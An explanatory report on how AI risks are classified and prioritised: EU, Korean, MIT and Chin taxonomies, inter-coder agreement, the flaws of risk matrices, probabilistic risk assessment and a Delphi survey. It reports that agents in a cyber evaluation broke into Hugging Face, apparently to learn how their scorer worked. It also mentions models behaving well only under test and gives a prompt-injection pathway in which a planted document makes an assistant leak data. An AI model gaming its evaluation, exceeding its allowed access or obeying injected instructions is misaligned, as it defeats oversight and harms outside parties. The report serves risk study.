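The EU's scheme is in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies can follow to meet some of their duties under the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the chapter, which is dated 10 July 2025. The European Commission appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting, according to the chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The EU is a member of the international network of institutes, but neither the network nor any national institute published the chapter.

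The code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding. The chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models on the EU market, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The code uses that term more broadly than the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although Bengio led the report and chaired one of the code's working groups. The code treats a criminal's use of a model to make a chemical weapon as a systemic risk, while the report classifies it as malicious use.

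CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that companies signing the code must always assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The companies must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes this search as a structured process in which companies consider the nature and sources of each risk.

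The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI divides the sources of risk into three kinds. *Capabilities* are what a model can do when someone makes it try. *Propensities* are what it tends to do without being pushed. *Affordances* are what its setting lets it do, for example through the tools and permissions a company gives it. In *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the law firm BCLP lists offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight among the capabilities, and unreliable performance, discriminatory bias and lawlessness among the propensities.

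Suppose an AI agent deletes a stranger's files. It must have the capability to find and delete files, and it may also have a propensity to carry on without asking when an instruction is unclear. It also needs an affordance, in this case access to the folder, which someone must have given it. Separating the three attributes helps in choosing a remedy. Further training might make the agent more cautious, while removing its access would protect those files even if the training failed.

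When the three headings sort individual sources, the scheme has one axis with three values, like the three categories in Bengio's report. It becomes three-dimensional only when a company describes the same risk under all three headings, as with the deleted files. Even then, the entries under each heading are open-ended, so they do not form a grid with a fixed number of cells.

Besides identifying the sources of each systemic risk, signatories must estimate its likelihood and severity to determine whether it is acceptable, according to the encyclopedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If a risk is too high, the company has to reduce it and repeat the assessment until every identified risk is acceptable. The Shanghai framework has a similar purpose, and its red lines cover nearly the same dangers as the code's four compulsory risks, though the two documents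 divide up the causes differently.

### How the axes compare with Korea's

Any comparison with Korea's map is provisional. The matches below are the closest if "stages" means stages in a system's life and "actors" means those who cause the harm.

| Korea's axis | Shanghai framework | MIT causal taxonomy | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | Threat source | Intent, in part | Propensities, in part |
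| Stages | No equivalent | Timing | No equivalent |
| Actors | Threat source, when it is a person or group | Entity | No equivalent |
| No equivalent in Korea | Deployment environment, enabling capability | None | Capabilities, affordances |

The closest match is between Korea's stages and MIT's timing, although MIT has only two main values and Korea may have more. MIT would class planning a model, collecting its data and training it as "pre-deployment", even if three different teams were responsible. Tse and colleagues also use stages, but to set out what a developer should do before development, before release and after release. The same risk can come up at each stage.

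The Shanghai axis "threat source" covers parts of two Korean axes, actor and cause. A criminal who uses a model to write malware and a bias in the training data are both threat sources in the Shanghai scheme, but in the Korean scheme the criminal would be an actor and the bias a cause. An official transferring entries from one scheme to the other would therefore have to examine each one individually.

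The axes that IST announced for the Korean map include neither a model's capabilities nor its environment. Staff might learn from a cell that criminals could misuse a model once it is in service, but they would need more information to know whether to test its knowledge of chemistry or its ability to imitate voices. The institute's director worries about agents with wider permissions than their users expect. Those permissions count as an affordance under the EU code, but on the Korean map they might have to go under "causes", together with defects in the model itself.

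None of the axes in the table records the kind of harm that results. MIT covers this with its second classification, and the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sorts risks mainly by impact. That report, which a Beijing safety institute and several universities helped to write, has five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, effects on society and people's thinking, and catastrophic risks. An official using only Korea's announced axes to find every risk to the power grid would need a separate label for those risks or have to search the map cell by cell.

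## How a risk is placed on three axes

Whichever three axes an institute adopts, someone has to read a description of each risk and pick one value for it on each axis. Researchers call this coding and the person a coder. The coder does not consider the risk's likelihood or severity.

### Choosing what to place

Before coding starts, the institute has to decide whether each entry is a hazard, an event or a harm. In the cloned-voice fraud, the hazard arises when a company trains the voice generator, the event is the phone call a criminal makes using the finished product, and the harm falls on the father, who never used the product. A coder who switches between the three will put the same fraud at two different stages, possibly without noticing.

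In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) separates hazard, event and consequence. For a biological attack, the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Other risks are harder to divide this way. Environmental damage from data centres builds up continuously, with no single event, and almost anything could trigger a war between countries racing to develop AI.

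Events are probably the best unit for a map of actors and stages, because an event usually has a date and someone who acted. A single hazard can lead to dozens of events, each of which can harm many people in different ways. For slow risks such as carbon emissions, the institute would need a special rule, for example to code the decision that started the process.

A risk map also needs a rule for what to include. CSET's scheme for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, is strict. According to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, an incident counts as AI harm only if someone or something suffered, a harm occurred or came to light, and there is a direct link to the behaviour of an AI system. A risk map needs a looser rule, since many of the dangers that worry an institute have not happened yet.

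### A rule for every value

Two people can apply labels such as "AI" and "intentional" differently, so each value needs a written rule covering what belongs under it, what doesn't, and how to handle borderline cases. For example, the rule for "post-deployment" might be that the event happens after people outside the developer can use the model. The rule would then need another sentence on whether a private trial with twenty customers counts.

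The order of the questions can also matter. MIT's test of intent depends on what the entity expected, so the coder has to identify the entity first, and a mistake there may lead to a mistake about intent.

An institute would do better to split MIT's catch-all value "other" into "unknown" and "mixed", because new evidence can move a risk out of "unknown", but a harm that a person and an AI system caused together will stay mixed.

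### Two coders and Cohen's kappa

The usual way to test such rules is to have two people code the same risks independently. CSET has two annotators do this for every incident it classifies. Colleagues review their labels, and staff check a random selection before publication. Mistakes can still get through, according to the AI Incident Database.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of risks to which both coders gave the same label. It flatters them, because they would sometimes agree even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

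κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 risks on MIT's entity axis and agree on 70. The first labels 50 risks "human", 30 "AI" and 20 "other", while the second labels 60, 20 and 20. By chance, both would choose "human" for 30 per cent of the risks (0.5 × 0.6), "AI" for 6 per cent (0.3 × 0.2) and "other" for 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 40 per cent by chance.

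κ = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These coders achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. With a sample of 100 risks, the figure is fairly uncertain (the 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.35 to 0.65).

The correction matters most when nearly everything gets the same label. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* applies MIT's axes to reported incidents, and in one edition only 2 per cent of them occurred before deployment. If two coders each label 2 out of 100 incidents "pre-deployment" and have one of those in common, they agree on 98 of the 100, but kappa is only about 0.49. If they have none in common, they still agree on 96, but kappa is just below zero, so the institute could truthfully report 96 per cent agreement even though its coders had no shared idea of what "pre-deployment"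 means.

Each axis needs its own kappa, since coders may agree easily on timing but hardly at all on intent. They will agree on the whole cell less often than on any one axis. If two coders agree on 80 per cent of risks on each of three axes, and their disagreements are independent, they will put about 51 per cent of the risks in the same cell.

It is unclear whether any team behind an AI risk scheme has published a kappa, a measure of agreement between coders. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much a risk's place on the map depends on who coded it. Chin's codings come from a single author, who lists the subjectivity of the dimensions among the paper's limitations.

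When two coders disagree, they compare their reasons. If one of them misread the description, they can correct the label. If both read it correctly but chose different values, the problem is in the rule, and they have to rewrite it and recheck the risks they had already coded. A third person can settle any remaining disagreements.

The institute should calculate kappa from the labels the coders chose before this discussion, because afterwards they will agree on everything. It should also keep those first labels, because a risk that two careful people labeled differently is probably hard to place, and an official who relies on its cell should know that. Even a high kappa shows only that the coders were consistent, since two people with the same training can make the same mistake.

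### Empty and crowded cells

The attributes tend to go together, so MIT's 1,480 classified risks are not spread evenly over its 27 cells. An even spread would put about 55 in each. People who mean to do harm with AI mostly use finished products, so "human", "intentional" and "post-deployment" often occur in the same entry. Other combinations are barely possible. For example, an intentional risk whose entity is "other" needs an expected outcome, but it must be unclear whether a person or a machine expected it.

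Nine of the 27 cells are for risks before deployment, and together they account for 2 per cent of the incidents in the incident tracker. Perhaps little goes wrong before a model's release, or quite possibly things go wrong inside companies, where no journalist sees them.

Staff can investigate an empty cell by trying to write a one-sentence scenario for it. If every attempt contradicts itself, they can mark the cell as impossible. If a scenario makes sense, they should ask whether their sources would have recorded such a case. A search of news reports won't find a training accident that a company kept to itself, so finding none there is little evidence that such accidents are rare. If the sources would normally record such cases but contain none, the empty cell is some evidence that the risk is rare. The map should mark these three situations differently, since readers can't tell them apart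 from a blank cell.

Crowded cells have the opposite problem, because they group harms that need different responses. In the same edition of the tracker, malicious actors accounted for 426 incidents (35 per cent), of which 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Those 329 make up about 27 per cent of all incidents in the tracker, and nearly all of them presumably belong in the cell for intentional human acts after deployment. A pension theft carried out with a cloned voice would share that cell with a campaign to mislead voters, although a bank might stop the theft and could do nothing about the campaign.

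A cell this full suggests that the axes are too coarse for that part of the field. The institute could split one of the values or add another axis, though either change would create more empty cells elsewhere. It should first check whether the cell is full because these incidents are common or because they are more often reported. Malicious actors accounted for 57 per cent of incidents reported in 2025, which could mean that fraud had grown or that newspapers had become more interested in it.

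### Early values for Korea's map

IST gave no values for Korea's three axes, but a slide in Korea AISI's presentation of 2025 shows an early version under the heading "Korean-style AI risk map", with a credit to MIT's repository. The labels most naturally group like this:

| Axis | Values |
|---|---|
| Actors | Human (general), human (malicious), AI (as a tool), AI (autonomous) |
| Stages | Design, development, deployment, use |
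| Causes | Shortcomings in the policy, social, technical or industrial environment |

Each axis has four values, which makes 64 cells. The slide clarifies several points that were unclear in IST's announcement, at least for this version. The stages are those of a system's life cycle, and an AI can be an actor. Intent is part of the actor axis, whereas MIT gives it a separate axis. The causes are gaps in the surroundings that let a harm happen, such as a missing law or safeguard. They have little in common with the three causes listed elsewhere in the slides.

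These three axes deal with causes and prevention. The slide also shows a second set of axes for consequences and response, with labels that include the type of harm (economic, cognitive, bodily or to a person's rights) and the ministry responsible. Each risk would have a position in both sets, so an official could look up, for example, every risk the health ministry is responsible for. The second set may have been dropped by December 2025, or IST may have left it out of the announcement.

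Korea AISI was still presenting the map as a sorting tool in February 2026. Its *Workshop Update* (2026), on a meeting with American experts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, described "AI Risk Mapping" as a way to identify and structure emerging risks in support of national security.

### Three cases on two maps

The placements below are illustrative and come from neither MIT nor the Korean institute. They treat the event as the unit.

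| Event | MIT's axes | Korea's early values |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal defrauds a father with a cloned voice | Human, intentional, post-deployment | Human (malicious), use, technical |
| A candidate cheats in an exam with AI glasses | Human, intentional, post-deployment | Human (malicious), use, policy |
| AI agents under evaluation break into a company | AI, intentional, pre-deployment | AI (autonomous), development, technical |

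The fraud is the easiest case to classify, because a person meant to deceive another and used a product already on sale. On the Korean actor axis, though, two values apply, because a malicious human used an AI as a tool. The table treats whoever decided on the act as the actor. The cause is harder to classify. "Technical" fits if the generator lets anyone copy a voice without proof of consent, but a second coder could choose "policy", arguing that the law should have required such proof.

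The exam case is a concern raised by the institute's director, not a documented incident. He told Kim Dong-won that AI glasses are hard to tell from ordinary ones, and that makers could build the same camera and transmitter into other objects, so invigilators who look only for known products will miss some devices. The table lists the cause under "policy" because the exam authority decides what candidates may bring and how to check it. It would be just as defensible to list the cause as a technical shortcoming, the lack of a reliable detector.

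In the table, "malicious" covers anyone who knowingly breaks the rules, so it includes the candidate even if he only wants a better mark and doesn't want to hurt anyone. If "malicious" required a wish to hurt someone, such a candidate would move to "human (general)", together with people who make honest mistakes.

MIT's intent axis is similarly difficult to apply if the unit changes from the event to the harm. The candidate intends to cheat, but he may never have thought about the harm, which is that an honest candidate loses a university place. Since the test is whether he *expected* the outcome, a coder would have to guess.

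In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

The intrusion has no clear value for intent. If the agents broke in to learn about the scorer, the break-in was a means to a goal, so it counts as intentional under MIT's definition. That reading assumes that an AI agent can expect an outcome in the sense the definition requires, which some coders will not accept. They might instead code the event from OpenAI's side, as unintentional, because the company presumably did not expect its agents to attack another firm.

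The stage is just as hard to assign. The agents were being tested rather than serving customers, which suggests "pre-deployment", but they acted on a real company's systems, as deployed agents do. If the models behind them were already on sale, a coder could reasonably choose "post-deployment". None of the four stages in Korea's early version covers evaluation, and "development" is only the closest match.

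The incident also needs more than one cell. The people who designed and ran the evaluation failed to contain the agents, and that event is human, unintentional and pre-deployment. The agents' attack is a second event with a different actor. The map needs the first entry to include the people who could have prevented the attack, and the second to give a reason to test how agents behave. The institute can enter both if it links them, so that nobody counts the intrusion twice.

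### What three axes merge

Neither map records that hundreds of agents acted together. Chin's scheme does, as one of its seven dimensions:

- *Intent* is whether someone means the harm.
- *Competency* is whether the harm comes from a model succeeding at something people don't want or failing at something they do.
- *Entity* is whether humans, AI or a combination of the two cause it.
- *Polarity* is whether it comes from one agent or from several interacting.
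- *Linearity* separates a direct chain of causes from feedback loops and cascades.
- *Reach* is whether the harm stays with those involved in the activity or spreads to outsiders.
- *Order* separates direct effects from later ones, such as political unrest after AI has caused mass unemployment.

Entity has three values and the other dimensions have two each, which gives 192 cells. Chin places six catastrophic risks in this space and writes "variable" where a risk could take more than one value on a dimension.

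| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single | Linear | Internal | First |
| Cyber offence | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single | Linear | Internal | First |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single | Linear | Internal | First |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Multiple | Non-linear | Internal | First |
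| Environmental | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | External | First |
| Geopolitical | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | External | Second |

Chin aims to match each value with suitable measures. For example, intentional risks call for checks on customers' identities, while unintentional ones call for studies of why AI incidents happened. Chin compares gradual loss of control to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when a single large order set off selling by automated trading programs. US shares lost almost $1 trillion and rebounded in less than half an hour. An analyst who examined each program separately could have missed the danger, which came from how the programs reacted to one another.

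Only two of Chin's seven dimensions, intent and entity, are also MIT axes. The last three risks in the table are identical on both, since all are unintentional with a variable entity. MIT's third axis, timing, probably would not separate them either, because data centres use energy both to train models and to run them, and an arms race continues before and after any one release. All three risks could therefore fall in the same cell, although they need different remedies. Cleaner electricity would reduce the environmental risk, and diplomacy would reduce the geopolitical one. In Chin's scenario, gradual loss of control begins with people losing their jobs to AI and being unable to afford basic needs, so much of the remedy is economic support.

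Three axes (entity, linearity and reach) are enough to give each of Chin's six risks its own combination, if "variable" counts as a value, so an institute may not need seven. The choice of axes matters more here than their number. However, six risks are a small sample, and Chin chose some of them because their combinations were distinct.

The result also depends on codings that a second person might dispute. Chin codes the reach of CBRN and cyber offence as "internal", although a released virus would kill people who had nothing to do with the model, and an attack on a power grid would leave bystanders without electricity. If a second coder changed cyber offence to "external", it would fall into the same cell as environmental risk on those three axes. Two of Chin's 42 labels also differ between the text and the summary table. For gradual loss of control, the text gives competency and order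 as "variable", while the table, followed above, gives them as "competent" and "first-order".

"Variable" also causes a problem by spreading a risk over several cells. If a person carries out the cyberattack, its seven labels match those of a biological attack. Chin also notes that nanoweapons and AI surveillance by authoritarian governments have dimensions similar to those of CBRN risk but come about in very different ways. To tell them apart, Chin adds a diagram for each main risk that follows one scenario step by step from hazard to harm and marks where someone could intervene.

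## How a place on the map becomes a score

A sorting map doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is. An institute deciding which of two risks to test first therefore has to estimate the likelihood and severity of each and find a way to compare the results. Some methods require only a table and a meeting, while others involve tracing each harm step by step or polling hundreds of experts.

### The likelihood–severity matrix

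A risk matrix is a table with grades of likelihood along one side and grades of severity along the other. Each square has a priority, often shown as a colour from green to red. An official who thinks cloned-voice fraud is likely but would do little harm finds the square where those two grades meet, which might be yellow. The squares look like the cells of a risk map, but the grades have an order, so a higher grade should never lower a risk's priority.

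In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) noted that organisations use risk matrices in areas including terrorism, road building and climate change, partly because national and international standards encouraged it. He also found little research that rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions.

Many organisations number the grades on each axis from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. Each of the 25 squares then has a score from 1 to 25, and the organisations deal with the highest scores first.

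### Scores with three factors

Engineers studying how a product might fail often grade each possible fault on how hard it is to detect, as well as on its severity and frequency. They give each grade on a scale from 1 to 10 and multiply the three, so a crack that inspectors can't see scores higher than an equally dangerous one that sets off an alarm. A detection grade would be useful for AI, because a model that behaves well only during tests is more worrying than one that fails them openly. But it would be hard to assign, since testers who have never caught a model doing this can't easily tell whether the behavior is rare or well hidden.

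Disaster planners multiply hazard, exposure and vulnerability to score risk. "Hazard" here means how likely and how strong an event such as a flood is, a narrower sense than "a source of possible harm". Vulnerability is how badly the event would harm the people or buildings in its path.

Cloned-voice fraud fits this formula quite well. Suppose a city has 100,000 households, each with a 1 per cent chance of receiving a cloned-voice call in a year. If 5 per cent of the households that get a call pay, and each loses €5,000, the expected loss is €250,000 a year (100,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × €5,000). If family passwords cut the share who pay to 2 per cent, the loss falls to €100,000. The multiplication works because every factor is a real quantity. If a planner replaced the figures with grades from 1 to 5, their product would not be in euros or any other unit.

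It is unclear whether any national AI safety institute uses a matrix or either of these three-factor scores for AI. A limited search in late 2026 found no document showing that one does. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts from the Korean and British institutes took part in a survey that estimated the severity of AI risks, but taking part doesn't commit their institutes to using the results. The Shanghai framework grades models with red and yellow lines, but no national institute published the framework.

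### Why multiplying grades misleads

Grades usually stand for quantities that grow much faster than the grades do. Suppose each step up multiplies the quantity by ten, so likelihood grade *k* means 10^(*k*−5) a year and severity grade *k* means 10^(*k*+1) units of harm.

| Grade | Likelihood a year | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
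| 5 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

A rare disaster has likelihood grade 1 and severity grade 5. Its score is 5 (1 × 5) and its expected harm is 100 units a year (0.0001 × 1,000,000). A more common accident has likelihood grade 3 and severity grade 2. Its score is 6 (3 × 2), but its expected harm is only 10 units a year (0.01 × 1,000). The institute would deal with the accident first, although the disaster has ten times the expected harm.

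Adding the grades puts the two risks in the right order, with 6 for the disaster and 5 for the accident. It works because the grades are exponents. With likelihood grade *L* and severity grade *S*, the expected harm is

10^(*L*−5) × 10^(*S*+1) = 10^(*L*+*S*−4)

so a higher sum always means a higher expected harm. The product *L* × *S* appears nowhere in this formula.

The sum works only because one step means a tenfold increase on both scales. If each severity grade meant a hundredfold increase, the institute would have to count severity twice (*L* + 2*S*). If the steps were uneven, neither formula would be reliable, and the institute would do better to use the quantities themselves.

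The 25 squares on this grid form 300 pairs, and multiplication reverses the order of expected harm in only four. In two other pairs, the squares get the same score even though their expected harm differs tenfold, and in 20 more, they get different scores even though their expected harm is equal. In total, multiplication gets about 9 per cent of the pairs wrong.

However, the errors follow a pattern, because multiplying the grades favours risks that are middling on both scales. A risk graded 3 on both scores 9, while the rare disaster scores 5, yet both have an expected harm of 100 units a year. Multiplication therefore underrates rare catastrophes, which safety institutes were partly set up to watch, as well as frequent small harms.

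Frequent small losses can get the same sum as rare ruinous ones, so an institute should publish the two grades alongside the sum. Kaplan and Garrick criticised averages for the same problem.

### Cox's results and the case for matrices

Real grades usually cover a range of values. If each grade covers a tenfold range, two risks in the same square can differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm. The ranges of expected harm in neighbouring squares can also overlap. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, summarises Cox's first result as follows: matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

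A matrix can also rate the smaller of two risks higher. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which an American military standard does this with two fuel leaks.

Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than chance at ranking risks if frequent harms tend to be small and rare ones large. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix rates a risk "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above. A risk with likelihood 0.3 and severity 0.45 has an expected harm of 0.135 and a low rating. Another, with likelihood 0.1 and severity 0.65, has an expected harm of 0.065 and a medium rating. If likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, as they do in these examples, every medium risk has a lower expected harm than every low one. The matrix then puts every pair of one low and one medium risk in the wrong order,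 while a coin toss would get half of them right.

AI risks may well follow this pattern, since small frauds are common and an AI-assisted pandemic would be rare and enormous.

Cox also worked out when a matrix's ratings can agree with the underlying quantities. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains the result for project managers. One condition is that every red risk must be larger than every green one. If the lowest likelihood grade starts at zero, a red square there would include risks with almost no expected harm, which would be smaller than some green ones. So no square in that grade can be red, however severe the harm. An institute could avoid this by starting the lowest grade at, say, 1 in 100,000, but it would then need another way to handle anything less likely.

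The boundaries between grades are also arbitrary, as Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out. Moving a boundary can change a risk's colour even though the risk itself is the same.

Talbot accepts that matrices have many limitations and that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings from them. He defends them because they get people talking, keep workshops focused and draw decision-makers' attention to the highest priorities. He thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also argues that the critics' findings hold mainly within the scope of their studies, because examining a poorly defined matrix without its inputs doesn't reflect how people use matrices in practice.

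This defence rests on a practitioner's experience and does not refute Cox's mathematics. The two men are mostly talking about different things, as Cox's results concern the ranking and the main benefit Talbot describes comes from the discussion before it. If one official calls a risk "rare" and another calls it "likely", they may discover that they were imagining different attackers. An institute can get that benefit without multiplying scores or using the colours to divide its budget.

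### From a hazard to a risk level

Probabilistic risk assessment takes longer than filling in a matrix. Analysts work out the chains of events that could end in harm, then estimate how likely and how severe each one is. The method became prominent during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the probability of accidents that damage a reactor's core.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI, with a spreadsheet workbook to guide the assessor. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of generators and transformers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways its makers never considered. The framework therefore uses broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of exact figures.

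The assessor starts with the features of the system, which Wisakanto and colleagues call aspects. The four groups of aspects are capabilities, specialised knowledge, affordances (such as internet access) and the areas of life where harm could occur. The assessor takes one aspect at a time, imagines it at the highest level plausible for that system, and keeps the others fixed. For example, the assessor might ask what could happen if the model's knowledge of biochemistry were as good as it could plausibly be but its access to the outside world stayed the same.

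For each aspect, the assessor considers harm from a system that works too well and from one that fails, much as Chin does. More thorough assessments also look at pairs of aspects, because cyber knowledge may be harmless until someone gives the model access to a network. Existing collections of risks, including MIT's repository, can suggest hazards to examine, and a national sorting map could too.

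The assessor then turns each hazard into a pathway with six parts. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that answers questions by searching a store of documents.

| Part of the pathway | In the example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The assistant can take in documents from outside |
| Hazard near the source | An attacker can add a document with harmful instructions |
| Intermediate step | The assistant processes the document and stores it |
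| Propagation | It recalls the instructions during a routine question and follows them |
| Hazard near the harm | It forwards sensitive data to someone with no right to it |
| Area of harm | People's privacy and security |

An assessor can build this chain from either end. Working forwards from a capability may reveal an unexpected harm, while working backwards from a leak shows what would have to go wrong first. The assessor can also ask how the harm might spread, for example through many companies using the same assistant.

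The assessor then grades severity and likelihood. Severity runs from HSL-1 (marginal harm) to HSL-6 (global catastrophe), with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. Each likelihood level is a range of odds over the assessment period. The assessor can use historical cases, test results or simulations as evidence, and must record the reasons, assumptions and doubts behind each estimate.

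Breaking a scenario into steps makes the judgements easier, but errors in the estimates multiply. In an invented example, an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting the document into the store within a year. The assistant then has a 20 per cent chance of following the instructions, and staff have a 25 per cent chance of failing to stop the leak. The overall probability is 0.5 per cent, or 1 in 200. If each of the three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be between 1 in 5,400 and about 1 in 7.

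At the end, the workbook produces a report card with combined risk estimates, a table that counts the scenarios at each level of severity and likelihood, and a log of the reasoning. The table is a kind of risk matrix, but readers can look up the scenarios behind each number. Wisakanto and colleagues advise against giving the whole system a single score, because that would hide the differences between kinds of risk.

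The estimates still depend largely on the assessors' judgement, because tests show only the minimum a model can do and many of the harms have never happened. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that a team make the estimates. If its members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate to avoid understating the risk. This is sensible for a safety check, but it pushes the results upwards, so they aren't directly comparable with another method's best guesses.

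The framework also favours breadth over depth. Wisakanto and colleagues would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Organisations can choose a quick or thorough version of the assessment, and a code on each result records which one they used. The workbook was still an alpha version in its first user tests, so there is no track record showing whether two teams would grade the same system similarly.

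### What the Delphi study asked

A Delphi study collects anonymous estimates over several rounds. Between rounds, participants see one another's answers and reasons and can change their minds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with three rounds, held between September and November 2025. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

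For each of the 24 subdomains of risk in MIT's repository, the experts estimated how severe the harm would be over the next five years, who was most vulnerable to it and who was responsible for addressing it. They also chose up to three risks that worried them most.

For severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including these two:

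| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

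The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make realistic and cost-effective efforts.

### The probabilities and how to read them

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. These were the five with the highest average severity:

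| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

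"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) also stayed above 10 per cent with mitigations, and every risk stayed above 5 per cent.

The order within the top five means little, because their average severities differ by only 0.05 points and their intervals overlap. Like multiplied grades, the averages can also give very different risks the same score. If one risk is certain to cause "substantial" harm and another has equal chances of "negligible" and "catastrophic" harm, both average 3. The first would cause at most 99 deaths, but the second could have an expected toll of more than 500,000. The separate column for catastrophe is therefore more useful than the average to an institute that worries about the worst cases.

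A catastrophe can be a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, a total surveillance state or the worldwide collapse of democracy, so a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe doesn't mean a 20 per cent chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind and that the thresholds may not be equally bad. They originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that each year.

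Readers also cannot combine the 18 risks into one probability, because one event could cause several of these harms and some of the categories overlap. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent (1 − 0.9^18). Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn readers not to infer a high one.

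MIT argues that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is a fair comparison if the estimates are roughly right, but 10 per cent is not a natural boundary here. Saeri and colleagues say small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across it.

### Where the experts disagreed

Most experts gave severity ratings that averaged close to "substantial", but they differed sharply on how likely a catastrophe was. They disagreed most about risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI systems pursuing their own goals. On the last of these, some experts thought current AI had no real goals, while others expected models to attack critical infrastructure. More rounds of the same survey probably wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

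The experts did not agree on the main concerns either. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 per cent of the experts put them among their top three concerns. Relying too heavily on AI ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity, possibly because every expert could choose any of the 24 risks as a concern but rated severity only in areas they knew.

The experts agreed more on who would suffer and who should act. They rated users and affected members of the public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Asking about vulnerability and responsibility separately avoids the confusion over what an "actor" is on Korea's map.

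### How far to trust the estimates

The participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. In addition, 79 per cent of the sample came from Europe or North America.

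The intervals in the table don't cover these problems. They show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so if the whole group is too pessimistic, the interval will be too high as well. Saeri and colleagues found their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", so an estimate of 20 per cent could count as consistent with one of 2 per cent. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, but for a much worse catastrophe, such as one that kills 800 million people.

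Some estimates rest on far fewer people than others. Up to 163 experts rated a single risk, but only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent with mitigations. The effect of those mitigations is also uncertain because Saeri and colleagues described them in one sentence. One expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a strict licensing law.

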